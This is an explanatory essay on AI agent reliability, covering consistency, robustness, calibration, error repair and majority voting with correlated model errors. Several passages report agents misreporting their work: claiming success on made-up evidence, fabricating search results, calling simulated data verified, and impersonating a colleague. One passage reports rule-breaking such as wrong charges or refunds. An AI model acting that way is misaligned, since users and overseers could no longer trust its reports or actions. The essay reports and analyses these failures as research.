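Pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k runs. It matters to a user who can recognize a good result and discard the rest. An airline whose agent must handle the same refund request correctly for every customer needs a high pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k runs. For agent B, pass^k is given by the formula p^N, with N counting repetitions instead of steps.

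Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists outcome consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84 for the 15 agents. With five runs per task, those scores mean that two runs on the same question had different outcomes about 26% of the time for the least consistent agent and 10% for the most consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 63% of GAIA questions correctly in a single run, with a consistency of 0.60. These two figures imply that it would succeed in both of two runs about 50% of the time, and in at least one about 75% of the time.

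An agent can be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate agent, which answered 13% of the questions correctly, had the same consistency score (0.84) as the most accurate, which answered 79% correctly. The score also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, because some tasks would come out the same way by luck.

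The preprint used a faulty formula that gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. In *New Paper*, an essay announcing the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. These older figures are in effect the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome, so they are not comparable with the new ones.

When the agents repeated a task, they tended to use similar tools in similar proportions but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

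### Wording and tool faults as performance shaping factors

Rabanser and colleagues divide the agent's success rate under each changed condition by its normal success rate and cap the ratio at 1. Of the study's measures, these ratios are the closest to the multipliers that human reliability analysts apply for stress or poor procedures.

Tool faults had little effect on most agents. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal success, and the other kept 62%. The test was milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's outline of the code, the program that injects the faults also retries each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. An agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that made 20 calls per task would meet at least one error in about 35% of runs. If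 it gave up at every error, it would keep about 65% of its normal success, so the higher figures do suggest that most agents can cope with an occasional error. They are little evidence of how agents would manage if a tool stayed broken.

Changing the format also did little harm, with ratios on GAIA from 0.91 to 1. Rewording did the most harm, with GAIA ratios from 0.66 to 1, and the median agent lost 18% of its successes. A person would hardly notice most of these changes. One rewritten question read, "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

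Some of that loss may not be the agents' fault. The researchers describe a filter for formatting debris and very short outputs, but no human check that each rewording kept every detail. If GPT-4o dropped an instruction about the answer's format, GAIA's exact matching would mark a correct answer wrong if it was written differently. Models may also have seen the original questions in training, since copies are online, which would make the original wording unusually easy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording hurt more on GAIA than on τ-bench because τ-bench's airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may search for the wrong thing from the start.

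The ratios for one model do not apply to the next, or even to the same model on other tasks. The table compares GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
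| Normal success rate | 33% | 60% | 63% | 80% |
| Ratio with tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio with changed formats | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Ratio with rewording | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Tool faults hurt GPT-5.2 more than any other condition on GAIA but did not hurt it on τ-bench. The τ-bench ratios are rough because each of the 26 tasks accounts for nearly four percentage points. GPT-5.5's ratio of 0.92, for example, reflects a loss of fewer than two tasks. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.62 on GAIA is harder to attribute to chance, since it means losing about 20 of the 55 questions the model would normally get right.

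HRA multipliers apply to the probability of failure, and converting the ratios changes which agents look fragile. These are five of the 15 agents on GAIA:

| Success, original wording | Ratio | Success, reworded | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.88 | 70% | 1.5 |
| 73% | 0.96 | 70% | 1.1 |
| 69% | 0.77 | 53% | 1.5 |
| 34% | 1.00 | 34% | 1.0 |
| 13% | 0.66 | 9% | 1.05 |

The last agent has the worst ratio but almost the smallest increase in failures, because it was already failing at nearly everything before the rewording. Across all 15 agents, rewording multiplied failures by 1.0 to 1.5. An analyst building a HEART-style table for agents could not responsibly enter a single number for "unfamiliar wording". A range would be possible, but it would apply only to these 15 models on these questions.

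The study also changed one condition at a time, so it cannot show whether the effects of rewording and tool faults multiply, add or overlap. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a change to the prompt, model or tools can invalidate earlier evidence, and that engineers should then retest whatever the change affects. On that view, any measured ratio applies only to the exact system tested.

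### Whether agents know when they have failed

An agent that fails often is easier to use if it can say which results to distrust. Rabanser and colleagues measure two parts of this ability. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. If an agent is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5. An agent that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

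Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench and fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA.

Part of the gain in calibration may reflect higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its success rate, so it looks better calibrated as it gets more questions right. The most accurate agent on GAIA succeeded 79% of the time and had a calibration score of 0.79.

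The study's combined measure, the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence (from 0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1). On GAIA, only two of the 15 agents clearly beat a constant forecast equal to their own average success rate. The most accurate agent's ratings scored 0.80, but it would have scored 0.84 by reporting 79% on every question. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows an agent's average in advance, though a user with a record of past runs could estimate it fairly well.

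### Small gains, and how small

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Averaged across the two sets of tasks, agents score from 0.69 to 0.87, while their success rates run from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress produced only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

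The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 supports this for consistency. On GAIA, the success rate nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.60. On τ-bench, the success rate rose by 19 percentage points and consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

The overall score is a weaker basis for the claim, because its scale is compressed. The agent with 17% success scores 0.69 mainly because it fails consistently and has few successes to lose when conditions change. It falls 0.31 short of a perfect score, while the best agent falls 0.13 short, which looks less like a plateau. Rabanser and his co-authors concede in their essay that a straight line through their early results would reach full reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They also chose their metrics before running the experiments,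 so they did not select them for showing slow progress.

The newest model in the study dates from May 2026. Princeton had not yet evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the results may not hold for later models.

The overall score excludes safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. GPT-4o judged whether each run broke a rule, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but GPT-5.5 still broke at least one in about 6% of τ-bench runs. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues note that relying on a language model's judgement is a limitation.

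### Whether high accuracy would make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues say that current agents are far from accurate enough for developers to work on accuracy alone and let reliability follow. They accept that this would work at the limit, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim certainty every time. At equal accuracy, an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because the owner can send those tasks to a person.

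The objection is partly right about consistency. Outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the average success rate. At 79% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0.34 to 1, so measuring it adds a great deal of information. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96, so measuring it adds much less. But 99% accuracy could still mean that the agent fails on the same 1% of tasks every time or that it fails on any task 1% of the time, and the difference matters for an agent that repeats one job daily.

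In the essay, the Princeton researchers argue that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They are responding to the view that users might tolerate a 1% failure rate even if the failures were unpredictable. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach the required accuracy. Both the threshold and the doubt are their judgement, not results of the experiments.

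The objection is weakest for robustness. A success rate describes how an agent performs under the conditions of the test, and no formula links it to the success rate under other conditions. An agent could complete 99% of an airline's test requests but far fewer when customers make the same requests in their own words.

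## How often agents notice and repair their own errors

An agent that makes several errors and repairs them can have the same success rate on a short test as an agent that makes none, because a success rate depends only on how runs end. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the trajectories and mark each error and repair.

### Counting errors and repairs

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, did this for 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or moved between applications. They call the resulting dataset ReInBench. An error could be a misread requirement, a wrong action or a loop that stalled progress. The researchers counted it as repaired at the first step where the record showed the problem was gone. In one run, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It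 recognized the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

Agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent never visibly recognized the error. For example, it might switch back and forth between two product pages and then pick the right one. If those repairs are not counted, the share falls to 39%.

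The counts for each model also show how many errors were left over:

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.9 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.8 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.7 | 33% | 0.49 |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, errors per run fell by almost half and the share repaired rose by 20 percentage points, which together cut unrepaired errors by two thirds. The share repaired also rose from 44% to 64% on tasks where all three desktop models made errors, so easier tasks don't explain the better repair rate. The GPT-5 row is not comparable with the others because its tasks were different. Its records also had no screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence to confirm a repair.

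All four models came out between February 2025 and January 2026, so the rates may be too low for the leading agents of late 2026.

Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, drafted the labels separately, and three researchers then checked every label. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, like the nurses whose colleagues told them what dose to expect. They reread a whole trajectory when the two models disagreed or a label was unclear, so an error that both models missed could easily have gone uncounted.

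### Repairs and finished tasks

ReInBench recorded outcomes for 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. Leaving some errors unrepaired evidently lowered the completion rate about as much as leaving all of them unrepaired.

About a fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded, so some errors were harmless, as most errors on airline flights were. Of the runs in which the agent repaired every recorded error, 40% still failed, either because the annotators missed an error or because of something nobody had classed as one. Errors are probably easier to repair on easy tasks, which are also easier to finish, so the gap between the 60% and 20% success rates likely overstates how much the repairs helped.

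Duan and colleagues also found that after a first successful repair, agents repaired the next error 76% of the time if it was of the same type and 47.5% of the time if it was of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. But an error type that an agent has already repaired is likely to be easy to repair, and that alone could produce the difference. A fairer test would take one error type and compare how often agents repair a repeated error after a successful repair and after a failed one.

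### Errors that announce themselves

Agents are much better at noticing an error when something in their environment reports it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this by planting faults in agents' tools over 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If false alarms are equally common when there is a fault, agents actually detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Telling agents to check after each tool call did not close the gap between error messages and wrong values.

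A larger study of naturally occurring errors had similar results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs on software repairs, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent ever acknowledged it. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged it. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

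The 30.5% is lower than ReInBench's 52% partly because it measures a harder kind of recovery. Rahman and colleagues counted only decisions that led away from any path to a solution, and they required the whole task to succeed, whereas Duan and colleagues required only that the local problem go away. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery findings as directional because the samples behind them are smaller.

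Results differed by type of task. On software repairs, agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, since agents in a software project can see from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the fix worked. This is plausible, but the command-line tasks may also have been harder, and the study did not vary the feedback on the same task.

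*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how failures develop in 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people finalized each one. In half of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without any message, so it built the site in the wrong place. It found out 21 steps later, when it tried to save the work and got an error that there was no repository there.

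Errors were common in successful runs too, and agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Similar shares of successful and failed runs contained an error signal (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal 92% of the time in successful runs, but in failed runs they did so before the error became unrecoverable only 37% of the time. In about a quarter of failed runs, the agent used most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem. In 26% of failed runs, it claimed success based on evidence it had made up.

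Zhao and colleagues put the median recovery window at one step after the deciding error. They measured it in hindsight by marking the point after which the agent never recovered, so the figure describes errors that agents failed to repair. It does not show that repair was impossible after one step.

### Whether one error leads to another

Rahman and colleagues also found that wrong steps cluster. In software repairs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For command-line tasks the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. THERP, a method nuclear analysts use, models the chance of an error after an earlier error as a weighted average of certain failure and the independent error rate. If the rate after a correct step stands in for the independent rate, the weight on certain failure is 0.39 for software repairs and 0.56 for command-line tasks. The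 first is between THERP's weights for moderate dependence (0.14) and high dependence (0.5), and the second is slightly above high dependence.

These weights probably overstate how much one error causes the next. Some runs are harder than others throughout, and pooling hard and easy runs makes errors cluster even when none of them affects the next step.

These figures also aren't recovery rates, because a step can be correct while the damage from an earlier one remains. After a wrong step in a software task, the next step was correct about 60% of the time, but about 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked fine.

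### Why studies of failed runs find almost no repair

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University (2026) studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find the earliest fault that led to each failure. Among the runs whose steps could be counted, which were most of the sample, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. About 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

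In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the fault before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on that evidence: in 41 runs agents never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

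Wang and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a run from another benchmark. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The Villanova study includes only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover from errors. Its rules also exclude repaired errors, because the recorded fault had to lead to the final failure. Agents did repair some errors in these runs, however. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the fault later than the step that earlier human annotators had called decisive, and in most of those the earlier step was a real error that the agents had fixed.

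ReInBench counted all annotated errors, including those in failed runs. On average, agents repaired 38% of the errors in failed runs and 72% in successful ones. So agents could repair about half of their errors overall even though no response in the Villanova sample removed the fault.

The 72% figure for contradicted faults also needs to be compared with successful runs. Those runs may often contain contradictory evidence that goes unused, and without a sample of them there is no way to tell how strongly ignored evidence predicts failure.

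Claude annotated all the Villanova runs, with one instance per run, and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators using the same rules. Wang and colleagues compared its answers with the older human labels on 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs, although they answered slightly different questions. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the agents are older than most in ReInBench.

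### Newer agents and inherited errors

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. It replayed failed runs up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the original error, then had an agent continue from there without telling it that anything was wrong. Agents noticed the error in at most 44.0% of cases and finished the task in at least one of three attempts in at most 25.5%.

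All the starting points came from failures, so the test covers only errors that agents had already failed to repair at least once. It shows that newer agents still struggle with such errors, but it doesn't measure how often they repair ordinary ones. The errors were also hard to notice, since the median error took 17 steps to become visible and the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots.

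Training can improve an agent's ability to notice its own errors. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on 8,600 examples of successful recovery, and the share of errors it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) concluded that computer-use agents lack both the tendency and the capability to recover on their own. They found that accurate recovery by a model closed much of the gap.

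### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show why repair matters so much in long tasks. At each step a run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that may still be repaired) or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03. A contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05, returns to clean with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated. So from one step to the next,

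clean(t + 1) = 0.97 × clean(t) + r × contaminated(t)

contaminated(t + 1) = 0.03 × clean(t) + (0.95 − r) × contaminated(t).

Suppose the recovery rate r is 0.25. After one step, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. After two steps, 94.8% are clean, 5.0% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. Wang and colleagues compare 100-step runs at this rate with 100-step runs without recovery. The middle row of the table adds a rate at which agents eventually repair half of their errors, close to the 52% in ReInBench.

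| Chance of repair per step (r) | Errors eventually repaired | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The second column follows from the relative odds of repair and failure, the two ways contamination can end. When r is 0.25, repair is five times as likely as failure at every step, so five in six errors (83%) are repaired. In the studies Reason compared, people detected 81% of their own errors, a similar share.

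Without repair, the clean share is p^N = 0.97^100, or about 5%. Repair raises it to 58%, even though the agent is no less likely to make an error at a clean step. To reach 58% without repair, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.54% per step.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate. This holds for the comparison they chose, but making fewer errors helps about as much. Halving the error rate with no repair would leave 22% of runs clean after 100 steps, almost the same as the 23% from repairing half the errors at the original rate. Long-run survival depends roughly on the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that end in failure, as in the formula e × (1 − r) for recovery at a single step. With r at 0.25, this product is 0.03 × 1/6, or 0.005 per step.

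The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to real agents. Unlike in METR's data, the hazard rate in this model never declines as the task goes on, although repair does make it lower. The rate starts at zero because a clean run cannot fail immediately, climbs to about 0.46% per step when r is 0.25, and then stays there. If the hazard rate really does decline for agents, repair at a constant rate can't be the explanation, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks becomes a more likely one.

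A constant r also ignores the difference between visible and silent errors. Suppose half of the errors trigger a message and half are silent, and the agent repairs the visible ones with probability 0.45 per step and the silent ones with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.25, but only 40% of runs are clean after 100 steps, instead of 58%. The silent errors stay in the run longer and cause five sixths of the failures. An analyst who measured r mostly on visible errors, which are the easiest to find in a trajectory, would therefore overestimate how many long tasks succeed.

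## Repeating and voting with AI models, and the errors they share

An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice. Engineers can get around this by splitting the work into very small steps, running each step several times and taking the most common answer. As long as most of the answers are right, the vote removes the wrong ones without anyone having to notice them.

Suppose an AI model gets a step wrong 5% of the time and five copies of it vote. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

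10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The three terms cover exactly three, four and five wrong votes. In a 100-step job where every step must be right, voting would raise the chance of success from 0.6% to 89%.

### A puzzle with a million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea on a very large scale in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely beyond about eight.

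MAKER made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. The prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that used a different disk. The model answered with a move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt.

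The model therefore never had to plan anything. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether language models can carry out a very long sequence of steps without a mistake.

For each move, MAKER kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the right answer has a single wrong rival and each vote is wrong with probability e, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

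e^k / (e^k + (1 − e)^k).

The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong move a thousand times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only very slowly as the task gets longer. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three to give at least a 95% chance of finishing, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least 3.1 million calls, which probably cost a few thousand dollars at OpenAI's list prices. The first three votes settled most steps, so the disputed steps added few calls.

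The method depends on small steps. If a model errs on 1% of moves and has to produce 1,000 of them in one call, it will get the whole sequence right about 4 times in 100,000. Correct answers would be so rare that the vote would need an enormous number of calls, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the job would cost about 23,000 times as much as with one move per call.

### The step that needed 18 votes

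The table assumes that a second call is no more likely to err on a move if the first one did. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is only weak evidence for the assumption, because if each run contained about ten errors, the result is compatible with as many as a quarter of them recurring.

Errors recurred in the full run. If they had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but the number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. MAKER discarded long or badly formatted answers and queried the model again,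 which removed many of these repeated errors.

One move, step 10,241, took 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Both answers moved disk 13 onto that peg but wrote the new position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate answers and the wrong vote was split. The right answer might have won less easily if MAKER had compared only the moves.

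The run does show that shared errors rarely won the vote on this puzzle. None of about a million decisions was wrong, so the true rate of wrong decisions is unlikely to be above 3 in a million, less than 0.3% of the model's error rate. But almost every step was the same kind of task, with one correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues warn that in a long task, even one step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole process fail.

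### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, apply voting to office work such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and finding clauses in contracts. Their system splits a job into small actions and collects five answers to each from GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. It groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the largest group. If the vote is contested, for example 3–2, it collects more answers, up to 13.

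They report 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for a single GPT-4o mini agent. The figure of 3.4 per million matches the defect target of Six Sigma, a method of quality control in manufacturing. They explicitly assume that errors in separate calls are independent and that agents that err do not systematically choose the same wrong answer.

The 3.4 figure appears to have been calculated rather than counted. According to an appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the five-vote sum above extended to more votes. But for 13 votes at 5% error, that formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4. The system collects 13 votes only when the first five are contested. Under its 60% threshold, a wrong answer with four or five of the first five votes would be accepted without further votes. If all wrong votes agree, as the formula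 assumes, this would happen about 30 times per million.

The amount of disagreement is another reason to doubt that the agents' errors were independent. If each of five agents erred independently on 5% of actions, two or more would be wrong on 2.3% of actions. Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of votes were contested. If "contested" means a split of 3–2 or worse, some actions were evidently much harder or more ambiguous than others, and the agents would tend to err together on those.

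### Putting shared errors into the arithmetic

In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, a simple way for nuclear engineers to allow for common-cause failures, like the faulty gauge that misled both the valve and the operator. The model attributes a share β of a component's failure probability p to causes that disable every copy at once, and the rest to causes that affect each copy separately. Analysts without better data often start with a β of about 0.1.

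When models vote, they all make a shared error with probability βp, which voting can't correct. Otherwise, each voter errs independently at a rate of (1 − β)p. With five voters, p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, all five are wrong together 0.5% of the time. Their separate errors, at a rate of 4.5%, produce a wrong majority another 0.085% of the time. The vote therefore fails about 0.58% of the time, five times as often as it would if all errors were independent.

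| Number of votes | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.58% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.50% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

Going from five votes to 13 cuts the error rate about a thousandfold in the middle column but barely changes it in the last. At the last column's error rates, the 100-step job would succeed 56% of the time with five votes, and adding more votes could not raise that above 61%.

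Changing how the votes are combined doesn't help much either when errors are shared. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who report either to one supervisor or to three team leaders, who each pass on their team's majority. If each worker errs independently 5% of the time, the version with team leaders fails about five times as often, because it discards information about how close each vote was. But if a tenth of the errors are shared, the two versions fail 0.50% and 0.51% of the time.

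Patel and colleagues have a similar formula for correlated errors, and they measured a correlation of 0.08 between different companies' models. With that correlation, their formula gives a failure rate of about 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, more than a thousand times the 3.4 per million they report. They also say that a vote among 11 agents could meet the target even with a correlation of 0.99. They seem to have solved for the share of errors that must be independent and mislabelled it as the share that may be correlated. By their formula, 13 voters could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

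The correlation between voters' errors doesn't determine how often a vote fails, even when the average error rate is known. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that with a very large number of voters, the majority is wrong as often as the voters meet a situation in which each is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the correlation is 0.08, the average error rate is 5%, and the correlation comes from occasional hard situations. If these make every voter wrong, they arise about 0.4% of the time, and the vote fails that often. If they make each voter wrong 60% of the time, they must arise about 1.2% of the time to produce the same correlation, so a large vote fails three times as often. If they make each voter wrong only 40% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right.

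### Programs that failed together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers proposed that several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, hoping that their errors would be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All of them passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more.

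Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But on 1,255 of the million tests at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so even programs written independently can fail together.

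A majority vote among three programs chosen at random would still have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. With independent errors, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Supporters of the method objected that students working without strict development rules were a poor test of it. They may be right about the size of the effect, but after the experiment it was hard to justify assuming independence without measuring it.

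### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have more reasons to make the same errors than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often agreed even when both were wrong. On four-option questions, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

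*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. With independent errors, a majority of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

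The correlations in these studies vary widely with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. In earlier research, the comparable figure for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is an extreme case, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This affects human forecasters too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them and the models.

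Developers also use language models as judges of other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten such judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Among the most accurate judges, the correlation between errors was 0.56, and two judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even when they came from different companies. By the formula, any number of such judges is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. When two checkers have the same error rate, this correlation is also the weight that THERP's dependence formula gives to certain failure, so these judges are slightly above THERP's level for high dependence. Of the combinations tested, panels that mixed leading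 models with open-weight ones made errors that were closest to independent and had the most accurate majority votes.

A model that judges its own work is likely to repeat its misunderstanding. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe an experiment by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a conventional program checked each plan and reported the faults, GPT-4 revised its plans until 88 were valid. When GPT-4 did the checking, only 55 were valid, and it approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans. Its miss rate of 84% was worse than that of the second nurses in the Australian drug trial. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may judge better, but the same model wrote the plans in both cases, so the difference in results came from the checking.

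### Which work suits voting

Voting works best on short steps with one right answer, where the system can compare answers exactly and a single call is usually right. Examples are copying figures from an invoice and applying a stated rule to a record. The step must also be safe to repeat.

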